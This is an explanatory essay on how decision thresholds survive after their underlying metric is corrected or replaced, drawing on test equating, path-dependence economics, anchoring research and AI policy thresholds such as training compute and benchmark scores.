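# Evaluation thresholds that outlast the measures they were set on

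## What a proxy, a cut-off and a formal replacement are

A threshold, or cut-off, is a value at which a decision changes, such as whether a candidate passes an exam, a bank comes under closer supervision, or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) has to notify a regulator. The people who set thresholds can rarely measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy, such as a test score in place of competence, and set the threshold on that. They may later correct the proxy or replace it with a better one, but the old threshold sometimes remains. It may still change decisions, or it may stay in the rules without affecting them.

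In an invented example, a board that licenses crane operators runs a written test of 100 questions and passes anyone who scores 70 or more. Candidates average 74, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. After some years the board finds wrong answers in its marking key, which had lowered good candidates' scores. It withdraws the test and announces a corrected one, on which the same candidates would average 80, with a standard deviation of 8. The pass mark stays at 70, and no one at the board remembers discussing whether to change it.

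The method in Pearson's *Formula for Equating* (Pearson is a testing company) places a pass mark the same number of standard deviations from the average on both tests:

new mark = new average + (new spread ÷ old spread) × (old mark − old average)

For the crane board, the equivalent cut-off is 80 + 0.8 × (70 − 74), or 76.8. An equivalent cut-off is the value on the new measure that marks the same real level as the old number did on the old measure. The board instead made a carry-over, which means it applied the old number unchanged to the new measure. A score of 70 on the corrected test matches only 61.5 on the old one, so keeping the number lowered the standard. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of candidates passed before and about 89% pass now.

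### The measure and the line

The score in this example is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) define a proxy as any output or property that a regulator uses to approximate its goal. They use "regulator" broadly, to include a market or a peahen choosing a mate.

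Some goals can't be measured directly. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things they can observe by assuming how the two are related. Those assumptions can be wrong. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes an employer who uses past salary to measure an employee's quality, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the measure. Even a careful proxy misses something from the start, for practical reasons that Braganza explains in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. Journal editors have to decide whether to accept a paper before they can find out whether its findings replicate, and a standardised test can include only a limited number of questions.

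Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. The rule has two parts, a metric and a number, and either can change without the other. They want policymakers to remain able to change both. They also concede that thresholds are crude, since most risks rise gradually but a threshold applies at a single point. For example, American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, though a toy at 101 is hardly more dangerous than one at 99.

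Educational testers call a cut-off a cut score. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME)'s *Assessment Glossary* defines it as a point on a score scale at or above which people treat scores differently from those below it. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, describes a procedure for setting one. Policymakers first name a level, such as "proficient", and educators write down what a student at that level can do. Judges then work out how many points such a student would earn on one particular test. Policymakers may still adjust the result, for instance because they would rather pass a marginal student than fail one. The cut score holds only for that test, although the written description could serve for any test of the subject. Zieky and Perie add that there is no "true" cut score to discover, and they advise checking the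 chosen one again once it is in use.

The most common metric for thresholds in AI policy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation on numbers with a fractional part. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. One of their examples is the Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold set by the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission explains that this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. The largest training runs probably passed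 10^26 operations in 2025, according to a law-firm blog's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is a proxy for what the model can do, which is in turn a proxy for the harm it might cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore rates compute as only a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Heim and Koessler accept this but defend compute as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can verify it. Measures closer to the harm are harder to take, and most are taken later.

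The other common kind of measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and evaluators use to compare AI models. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. By this definition, nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks it studied were saturated. If the leading scores bunch together further down, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. A benchmark on which models reach human-level scores is not necessarily saturated, since models at that level can still differ measurably.

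A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but it may still separate them from weak ones. A cut-off set well below the benchmark's ceiling can therefore keep sorting models sensibly.

### Three situations that people run together

Formal replacement is an announced decision by the responsible body to drop a metric, correct it, or switch to a different one. Each of these calls for different evidence. People who complain about outdated thresholds often don't address whether anyone has made such a decision.

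In a formal replacement, the responsible body replaces the metric but keeps the threshold's number, as with the crane board. Only this is the strict case of a threshold outlasting its measure. Because there is both an old and a new scale, an analyst can ask where the old threshold falls on the new scale and how many cases lie between that point and the number that was kept.

A weakened measure is still the one in the rules, but it tracks its target less closely than it used to. Technical progress can cause this. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model over time. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with half the threshold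 compute could perform like one trained with 2.5 to 10 times the threshold.

People's responses to a measure can also weaken its link to what it stands for. John and colleagues describe how French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid a bounty for dead rats and later, when the corpses piled up, for rat tails alone. Soon rats without tails were running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. The switch from corpses to tails was a formal replacement, but tails also became weaker evidence of dead rats without anyone announcing a change. John and colleagues stress that such failures are often only partial, and a weakened proxy can still be quite informative.

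The last possibility is a copied number, where a government repeals a rule or lets it lapse, and the drafters of another rule reuse its figure. Suppose the crane board closes before correcting its test, and a port authority writes "70 on the board's test" into its own hiring rules. The test is as good or bad as it was, but the cut-off no longer has the old rule's authority behind it. The reasons for the old rule may not apply either, if the port's needs differ from the board's.

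Later sections label each example as a replaced measure, a weakened measure or a copied number. A legacy cut-off is a threshold set on an earlier metric and still in use after that metric was replaced or lost its validity, which is a little wider than the strict case.

Some cases are hard to label. A metric can change while its name stays the same. Heim and Koessler would count only the compute in the main training run and leave out later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), while a regulator might count both. A regulator that switched from one count to the other would have replaced its metric, even if its rule used the term "training compute" throughout. It can also be unclear which body is responsible. A benchmark's makers may publish a corrected version while a company that set a cut-off on the old version makes no decision. This is a formal replacement for the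 benchmark, but the company's rule becomes a replaced measure in the strict sense only if the company adopts the corrected version and keeps its number the same. If the company stays with the old version, its measure has weakened.

### The number, the classifications and the old measure

An old threshold can persist in several ways. The number may stay in use, as the crane board's 70 does. Past classifications may also stand after the number changes. For example, the board could move to 77 and let everyone who qualified at 70 keep their licence. Leaving earlier cases as they are when the rule changes is called grandfathering, and the board could do it without still believing in the old mark. Finally, the old measure may stay in use beside the new one, if employers keep asking applicants for their score on the withdrawn test because they have twenty years of those scores for comparison.

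It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for another. A register full of operators who passed at 70 does not show that 70 affects anyone applying today. But past classifications can influence new decisions. If the board chose its next pass mark so that most existing licence holders would clear it, the old mark would help determine the new one without appearing in any rule.

### When survival amounts to influence

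An old cut-off can persist without affecting any decisions. It influences a decision if the decision would have been different had the cut-off never existed. At the crane board, a candidate who scores 90 would pass and one who scores 50 would fail under any mark the board could plausibly have chosen. Only the results of candidates who score between 70 and 77, roughly 24 in every 100, can therefore show whether the old cut-off has an influence.

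The equivalent cut-off of 76.8 still depends on the old one, because the calculation starts from 70. A board that equated its tests properly would also be influenced by the old cut-off, though with good reason, since it would be holding candidates to the same real standard. If the board had never had a pass mark, judges would have studied the corrected test afresh and might have chosen 74 or 81. Comparing 70 with 76.8 isolates the effect of repeating the bare figure. Measuring the effect of the old standard as a whole requires comparing 70 with the result of a fresh study.

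An old cut-off can influence only part of a decision, as in a teaching example from the FSBPT, the American federation of boards that license physical therapists. An imaginary board for theme-park staff asks ten experts to rate its exam, and their ratings average 80%. At that mark only half the candidates would pass and the parks would run short of staff, so the board proposes its "time honored" 70% instead. The shortage explains why the board wants a mark below 80, but not why it chose 70 rather than 73. Without the old figure, the board would probably still have lowered the mark, but quite possibly to a different number.

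Nobody can observe what would have happened without the old cut-off, so the evidence is always indirect. Experimenters can show an old number to some people and withhold it from others. Analysts can compare bodies that inherited a number with bodies that started without one, or read what drafters wrote about their reasons. Two of the mechanisms they look for are anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later numerical judgement towards it, and path dependence, in which earlier choices shape a present one, though the original reasons for them may no longer hold.

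Another possible explanation for any such finding is that the responsible body justified the number anew. According to the Center for Assessment's *Re-Envisioning Performance Standards Validation*, when a test changes, testing programmes commonly bring stakeholders together to review the existing standards, usually in a modified version of the original standard-setting exercise. If a panel like that examined the corrected crane test and confirmed 70, the mark would rest on the panel's reasons and no longer on the board having forgotten to change it. The confirmation would be much stronger evidence for 70 if the panel reached it without knowing the old mark, because a panel that starts from 70 may only be agreeing with what it was shown.

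Or the board may have kept the number for stability. Training schools have built courses around 70, employers recognise it, and each change brings appeals. This is only partly a rival explanation. If it is right, the old cut-off still made a difference, because without it there would have been nothing to keep stable, but the board did not act from inertia or by mistake. A record in which the board acknowledged that 70 now meant a lower standard, and accepted that for the sake of continuity, would support this explanation.

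The remaining possibility is that the new measure happens to give the same cut-off. Had the correction left the average at 74 and only narrowed the spread to 8, the equivalent cut-off would have been 70.8, and keeping 70 would have changed the result for fewer than 4 candidates in 100. An unchanged number therefore means little until someone has worked out where the old cut-off falls on the new scale. That calculation is not always possible. NCME reserves the word "equating" for alternate forms of one test, and uses a looser term, "concordance", for linking tests that measure similar things. If a regulator replaced training compute with a count of users, no formula would convert one into the other, and the only way to compare the two cut-offs would be to check which models fall on either side of each.

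## Why an old cut-off may survive, and when keeping it is reasonable

Suppose the crane board calculates that its pass mark of 70 should now be 76.8. It may still have good reason to keep 70. Rewriting contracts and courses costs money, and so does licensing weaker operators, so the board has to compare the two costs. Economists have studied a similar problem called lock-in, in which so many people have adapted to a standard that nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

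### How a standard locks in

The usual example of a standard that outlasted its original reason is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economist Paul David, tells its history. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its metal arms would clash less often. Rival makers soon found other ways to prevent jamming, and there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. American manufacturers were still settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, despite these alternatives.

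David attributes QWERTY's survival to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which schools first taught on QWERTY machines. As more offices bought these machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy them. He names three conditions that made this possible: the keyboard had to match what the typist had memorised, the system became cheaper to use as more people joined it, and typists could not easily undo their training. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply by then, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

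Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) turned the same idea into a mathematical model. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. In the numerical version that Puffert gives in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, a user gets 10 points from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten users who have already chosen the same one. At first users choose the technology they prefer, and the lead moves back and forth. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, its popularity outweighs the 2-point difference in preference, and every later user chooses A, including those who prefer B.

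In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technology locks in when its lead exceeds the other group's natural preference divided by the gain from each extra user (here 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 users). One technology always reaches that lead eventually, but nobody can tell in advance which. A lead of just 10 users gives A about a 75% chance of getting there first.

Neither outcome is worse than the other in that version. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves three times as much with each adoption. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so everyone chooses A. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to a newcomer, whereas B would have been worth 31 if those users had chosen it instead.

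A cut-off usually has no rival at the start, so neither case fits it closely. The nearest match is a situation that Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, considers the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. When conditions change, better alternatives can't get started because users and their equipment have already adapted to the old technology. One of his examples is the programming language FORTRAN.

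### What comes to depend on a cut-off

The crane board's 70 could become locked in this way. Employers put it in their contracts, insurers ask for it before they cover a building site, and training schools write mock exams around it. Each use makes the number more useful to the next user, since a school that teaches to 70 can place its students with any employer who asks for 70. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the codes and information channels that organisations rely on to durable equipment. Twenty years of records that list operators as above or below 70 are somewhat similar, and they lose some of their usefulness if the cut-off changes.

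Unlike typewriter buyers, the board can announce one date on which everyone switches. But it can change only its own rules. A port authority that copied the 70 may keep it for years after the board has moved to 77, and a school that trains operators for both bodies then has to teach to two marks. Lock-in is therefore likely to be strongest where a number appears in contracts and rules that the responsible body does not control.

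Many of these people depend on the figure 70, not the standard behind it. The board could therefore convert scores before reporting them, so that a 76.8 on the corrected test appears on the certificate as 70. Contracts could then stay as they are without any fall in the standard. Like the typewriter makers, the board would be changing the part that is easy to change. This makes widespread reliance on 70 a weaker reason for a carry-over than it seems.

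### Survival without inefficiency

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists move too easily from "history explains this" to "this is a mistake". They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice persists but does no harm. If 70 and 72 would have served equally well, a board that uses 70 because it started there has lost nothing.
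- Second-degree: people chose as well as they could with what they knew, and later learned that another choice would have been better. The crane board did this when it set 70 on a test without knowing that the marking key was faulty.
- Third-degree: people could have reached a better outcome at a cost they knew to be worth paying, and did not. The board would be making this mistake if it knew that 70 was now too low, could change it for less than the change was worth, and left it.

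Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of switching as a real cost. If moving to 77 would cost the industry more than it saved, keeping 70 is efficient, even if the number looks odd.

They doubt that avoidable mistakes are common in markets. In Arthur's example, users who knew that B would eventually bring higher returns could choose it from the start, and if nobody knew, the mistake was not avoidable. An avoidable mistake therefore requires someone who knows about B's advantage but fails to profit from it. Normally such a person could buy the rights to B, sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the money from later ones. This argument is much weaker for pass marks, because no firm owns the number 76.8 or would profit from persuading employers to adopt it.

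The QWERTY dispute was largely about how much better the rival Dvorak keyboard was. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient solutions to their users' needs.

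Laboratory results are mixed too. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran sixty rounds of competition between a better and a worse platform, and their subjects never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). *Platform selection in the lab* replicated this result, but coordination broke down after a seemingly harmless change to the payoffs. Efficiency also suffered when the worse platform began with a monopoly. That condition is the most similar to an old pass mark, which is normally the only one in force, though a game with a few players is very different from a licensing system.

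In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), David replies to his critics that he and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a stable situation, good or bad, that people will not leave unless something from outside disturbs it. He also considers the third-degree category nearly empty by definition, because if everyone would gain by leaving even after paying all the costs of leaving, rational people would already have left. But a situation that is too expensive to escape may still have been worth avoiding, and David wants economists to count the cost of escape as part of the harm. For example, the expense of amending every contract that mentions 70 is a reason for the crane board to keep 70 today, but nobody would face that expense if the contracts had said "the board's current pass mark" from the beginning.

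Puffert's strongest case of waste is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. He cites Scott's finding that larger, modern wagons and matching track facilities would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other private owners controlled many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. No railway would save much until most of the old wagons had gone. The change came only after the state nationalised the railways and the collieries. Puffert isn't certain that this was third-degree path dependence, because Scott did not ask what it would have cost to change the rules earlier. It is still good evidence that a wasteful standard can last for decades when the people who would pay for a change would not benefit from it.

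### How long to leave a cut-off alone

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives a general test for a single switch: the present value of the gain must exceed the cost of switching. A cut-off on a changing measure needs more than one switch, because the new number will also become outdated, so the board has to decide how often to revise it.

Let K be the cost of one revision, including what everyone else spends on adapting to it. Just after a revision the cut-off causes no loss. The yearly loss then grows steadily, so that after t years it is running at a × t per year. If the board revises every T years, the losses in one cycle add up to aT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height aT. Adding K and dividing by T gives:

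average yearly cost = K/T + aT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −K/T² + a/2 = 0, and therefore:

T = √(2K/a)

Suppose a revision costs $9,000 and the yearly loss grows by $2,000 each year. In thousands of dollars, K = 9 and a = 2, so the best interval is √9, or three years.

| Years between revisions | Revision cost per year | Average loss per year | Total per year |
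|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

A board that has known for two years that its cut-off is slightly wrong is not necessarily negligent. With these numbers, it should wait until the loss reaches $6,000 a year, which is also the average yearly cost of the best schedule. Small mistakes about the interval add little cost, and even waiting six years instead of three raises the average by only a quarter. But if the board never revises the cut-off, the loss keeps growing.

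Lock-in raises K, the cost of a revision. If so many contracts depend on the cut-off that revising it costs four times as much, the best interval between revisions doubles from three years to six. At the original cost, the interval halves to a year and a half if the measure goes stale four times as fast.

The answer also depends on whose losses the board counts. A board that pays the whole cost of revising but suffers only a quarter of the loss would behave as if a were 0.5 and revise every six years, although every three years would be best overall. An outsider could call that inefficient even though the board had calculated correctly for itself.

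It is reasonable to assume that the loss grows steadily when a measure weakens, as a compute threshold does while algorithms improve, but not when the measure is replaced. When a body switches measures and keeps the number, the whole loss begins at once. If the loss then stays at $2,000 a year and resetting the number costs $9,000, a reset pays for itself only if the new measure stays in use for more than four and a half years, ignoring interest. In practice, the reset cost K is probably lowest at the moment of replacement, because the board is already reprinting its handbook and warning the schools. Keeping the old number at that point is therefore harder to defend than keeping one that has become outdated between revisions.

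The formula is least useful where the main danger is a rare disaster, because it may be impossible to estimate *a*. A board that guesses too low will wait too long.

### What a carry-over does to results

Keeping an old cut-off can change many results even when the new measure is plainly better. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 60%. Its makers discover that errors have made 30 of the tasks unsolvable, and they remove those tasks. Passing the old test therefore required solving 60 of the 70 remaining tasks, so the equivalent cut-off on the corrected test is 60/70, or 85.7%. If the makers keep the 60% mark, a system needs to solve only 42.

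| Sound tasks solved | Old score | Corrected score | Result on old test | Result at 85.7% | Result at the old 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 57.1% | fail | fail | fail |
| 49 | 49% | 70% | fail | fail | pass |
| 60 | 60% | 85.7% | pass | pass | pass |

The system that solves 49 tasks is no better than before, but its score has risen from 49% to 70%, so it now passes. Every other system that solves between 42 and 59 tasks also goes from failing to passing. Whether keeping the 60% cut-off is lax depends on what passing leads to. If a pass earns a licence, keeping it allows weaker systems to be licensed. If a developer has to add safeguards once a system reaches 60%, keeping it means more systems get safeguards, which is the more cautious error.

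Sometimes 60% is still the right mark for the corrected test. If the makers chose it because they wanted systems to complete six in ten tasks of this kind, the faulty test was much harder to pass than they intended, and the corrected test applies the standard they wanted. But if they chose 60% because systems with that score had proved reliable in use, they need to raise the mark to 85.7% to select equally reliable systems. An analyst needs to know how the makers chose the original mark before calling an unchanged one an error.

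The 85.7% figure also assumes that nobody scored on the faulty tasks. If those tasks had been multiple-choice questions with four options and no right answer, a system that guessed would have matched the marking key on about 7.5 of the 30. An old score of 60 would then have included about 52.5 points from the sound tasks, and the equivalent cut-off would be 75%.

### Equating, and when it fails

Counting tasks is enough when the new test is a subset of the old one. In other cases, testers use equating, which finds the scores on two versions of a test that mean the same thing. The earlier formula for the crane board is one method, and another matches percentiles. If 34% of candidates score below the old cut-off of 70, the new cut-off is the score that 34% of them fall below on the new test.

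Both methods need data from the same people sitting both tests, from two comparable groups sitting one test each, or from two versions that share some questions. Without any of these, a rise in the average score could come from an easier test or better candidates.

Equating also requires the two tests to measure the same thing, but the formula produces a cut-off whether or not they do. Suppose the crane board replaces its written test with a practical one in a yard, on which the same candidates average 60 with a standard deviation of 12. The formula turns the old 70 into 60 + 1.2 × (70 − 74), or 55.2. About 66% of candidates pass, as before, but many of them are different people. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated, 1 means they rise together perfectly), about 30 in every 100 candidates get a different result. Half of those know the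 theory but handle a crane badly, and the other half handle a crane well but don't know the theory. Between two versions of the written test with a correlation of 0.95, only about 9 in 100 would get a different result.

The converted cut-off also depends on which candidates are used to calculate it. Suppose the board uses recent school leavers, who average 80 on the written test and 50 on the practical one, with the same standard deviations as before. The old 70 then becomes 38 instead of 55.2. Such a large difference would be unlikely with two versions of one test, because a group that does well on one version usually does well on the other.

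No mark on the practical test can preserve the old standard, because the old standard concerned written knowledge. The board could use 55.2 to keep the pass rate steady, or ask judges to decide what a safe operator must be able to do with a crane and set the mark from that. If it kept 70, only about 20% of candidates would pass, and nobody would have chosen that pass rate for a reason.

### How common this is

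Theory can't establish how often old cut-offs outlast their measures, or how often they do harm. David wrote in 1985 that his keyboard story did not show how much of the world works this way, and fifteen years later he still considered it an empirical question. His critics have not settled the question for cut-offs either. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but they added that less is known outside markets, where most regulators and examiners work.

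We can't estimate how often old cut-offs survive from well-known cases, because people write about cut-offs that stayed the same and seldom about a board that quietly raised its cut-off from 70 to 77. A fair estimate would have to start from a list of formally replaced measures, compiled by someone who did not yet know what had happened to their thresholds.

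## Experiments on whether a withdrawn number still sways judgement

The crane board might keep 70 because of lock-in, since contracts and courses depend on it. But even board members who want to set a new mark may be unable to ignore the old one. Psychologists have studied this problem for about fifty years, mostly by testing people individually with numbers they had no reason to take seriously.

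### Anchoring on an arbitrary number

The classic demonstration of anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), used numbers that had nothing to do with the question. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

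The wheel numbers were 55 points apart and the medians 20 points apart, so the estimates moved by 20/55, or about 36%, of the gap between the anchors. A simple way to model this is to treat each answer as a blend:

answer = (1 − w) × own view + w × anchor, where w is about 0.36

Suppose the crane board's members would have chosen 76.8 if they had never seen the old mark. With the same weight on 70, they would choose 0.64 × 76.8 + 0.36 × 70, or about 74.4. About 76% of candidates would then pass, compared with 66% at 76.8 and 89% at 70. The weight varies widely between tasks, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that anchoring would usually produce a new mark between the old one and the right one. If a board keeps exactly 70, lock-in or inattention is a more likely explanation than anchoring.

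The basic anchoring effect is very reliable. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, retested 13 psychological findings with 36 groups totalling 6,344 participants. Four of the questions tested anchoring. In one, participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low and then estimated the height of Mount Everest. The four anchoring effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.8 is large. All four effects were statistically significant in all 36 groups. In the same project, two subtler cues, a faint picture of banknotes and photographs containing an American flag, did not change people's political views.

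Anchoring is also weaker when the number has nothing to do with the question. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) gave 549 students an "identification number" of around 1,930 and later asked them how many physicians the local phone book listed. The effect was strong among students who had first compared their number with the number of physicians, but there was no reliable effect among those who had only checked that their number had four digits. In another experiment, students who copied five pages of numbers gave higher estimates of how many of their fellow students would get cancer, but those who copied one page did not.

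A stray number therefore seems to affect an unrelated judgement only if people have given it some attention. Board members have given an old pass mark plenty of attention, because they have printed, defended and applied it for years. Unlike an identification number, the pass mark also looks like a possible answer to the question they face.

### Whether warnings help

Wilson and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect. They gave 408 students the physicians question and warned seven groups in different ways. They told some groups that having a large number in mind would raise their estimates, and even which number would do it. Every warned group still gave significantly higher estimates than students who had seen no number.

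| What the students had seen | Average estimate of physicians |
|---|---|
| No number | 219 |
| A number, before any warning | 745 |
| A correct general warning, then a number | 487 |
| A correct warning about the specific number, then the number | 539 |
| A number, then the same specific warning | 501 |
| A false warning that the number would lower estimates, then the number | 641 |

The warnings may have helped, although Wilson and colleagues call them unsuccessful. The number raised the average estimate by 526 without a warning and by 268 to 320 with a correct one, so correct warnings may have removed 40 to 50% of the effect. This comparison is rough because the estimates varied widely and the standard test showed no reliable difference between warned and unwarned groups. Firmer evidence comes from the students who were warned after answering. They lowered their estimates significantly,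 but not by enough to remove the number's effect.

Wilson and colleagues argue that people can't observe how far a number has moved them, so they don't know how much to correct. In the experiment with 549 students, 79% of those who had received a number said it had no effect on them, yet their average estimate was 322, compared with 221 among students without a number. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, offering a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer did not weaken the effect.

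In Wilson and colleagues' first experiment, 116 students drew the number 1,930 or no number from a bag and then estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The number anchored only the estimates of students who knew little about the subject. The researchers left knowledgeable students out of their later experiments, so their results on warnings concern people who were mostly guessing. Other researchers dispute whether knowledge generally protects people from anchoring. Even if it does, a board setting a pass mark does not have a fact to remember the way the knowledgeable students did.

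The source of the number may matter too. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* argues that anchoring has more than one cause, and that warnings and incentives work differently on each. One cause is that people start from a number of their own and deliberately adjust it, but stop too early, so extra effort could take them further. Another possible cause, which Wilson and colleagues credit to Chapman and Johnson, is that a number brings to mind reasons why it might be right, and extra effort might then only produce more reasons. The crane board's 70 could have either effect. Members who treat it as a known mistake and move up from it should benefit from taking more care, but members who ask whether 70 is still defensible may not.

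### Information that people have learned to distrust

The number from the wheel of fortune was never evidence about Africa, so that experiment differs from the case of a retired pass mark, which was once the board's best judgement. Experiments in which people first believe something and then learn that it is false are a closer match.

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after its original basis has gone. In a classic experiment, students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores that the experimenters had fixed in advance. The experimenters then told them that the scores were fictitious. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs.

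Psychologists call a similar effect in corrected news reports "continued influence". Readers of a story about a warehouse fire kept blaming flammable materials in a closet after a correction said that the closet had been empty. They did this less when the correction also gave another cause for the fire. This suggests that a board would do better to announce a new mark with its reasons than to declare the old one invalid. The influence that remains after a correction is usually small, however, so these experiments do not suggest that people ignore corrections.

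Lawyers face the same problem when a jury hears evidence it is not allowed to use. In a pooled analysis of 48 experiments with 8,474 participants, such evidence reliably affected verdicts, and an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. In some individual experiments, however, people ignored the evidence completely, and in others they overcorrected and favoured the side it was meant to hurt.

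Whether people disregard excluded evidence can depend on why it was excluded. In one experiment, mock jurors used evidence that the judge had excluded on grounds of due process, but disregarded the same evidence when it was excluded as unreliable. A pass mark based on a faulty marking key is more like the unreliable evidence, so people who know about the fault may find that mark easier to disregard than one that a board withdrew for administrative reasons.

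### Judges and numbers they may not use

Judges are trained to set information aside. An experiment published in 2005 tested 265 sitting American judges at five conferences. Some read about a teacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident, then decided how much the company responsible should pay for his pain and suffering. In some versions of the case, the teacher's lawyer had demanded a particular sum during settlement talks that the judge held before the trial. American rules of evidence do not allow a judge to use such a demand, and the case materials reminded the judges of this.

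| Demand in the settlement talks | Judges | Average award | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| No figure (second comparison group) | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

The low demand cut the average award by more than half, and the high demand nearly tripled it. The medians moved less, by 17% and 43%, because a few very large awards strongly affect an average. Both differences were statistically significant, and the demands shifted the whole range of awards.

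This is good evidence that professional training and an explicit rule do not stop a number from swaying people, but weaker evidence that people keep relying on a number they know to be wrong. The experimenters concede that the demand was arguably relevant, since it revealed how badly the teacher believed he had been hurt. The law excludes such demands so that people can negotiate freely, whether or not the figures are sensible, so a judge who let the demand count was breaking a rule but not necessarily reasoning badly.

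The judges' ability to disregard other kinds of information varied. In a contract dispute, 25 of 45 judges who knew nothing of a damaging recording found for the plaintiff, compared with 7 of 24 who had heard it and had themselves ruled it confidential. But judges ignored a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when they decided whether the police had had good enough grounds for it.

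### Language models as graders

AI developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the prompt for a new grading may include scores from earlier rounds. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether those scores affect the new grade. They asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance, and collected about 185,000 usable gradings. In one version, the grader saw only the task, the text and the marking guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision, gave the number of the attempt and reported an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

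Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given this extra information. The average drop ranged from about 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, though the texts had not changed. Two of the Llama models showed no reliable change in acceptance rate.

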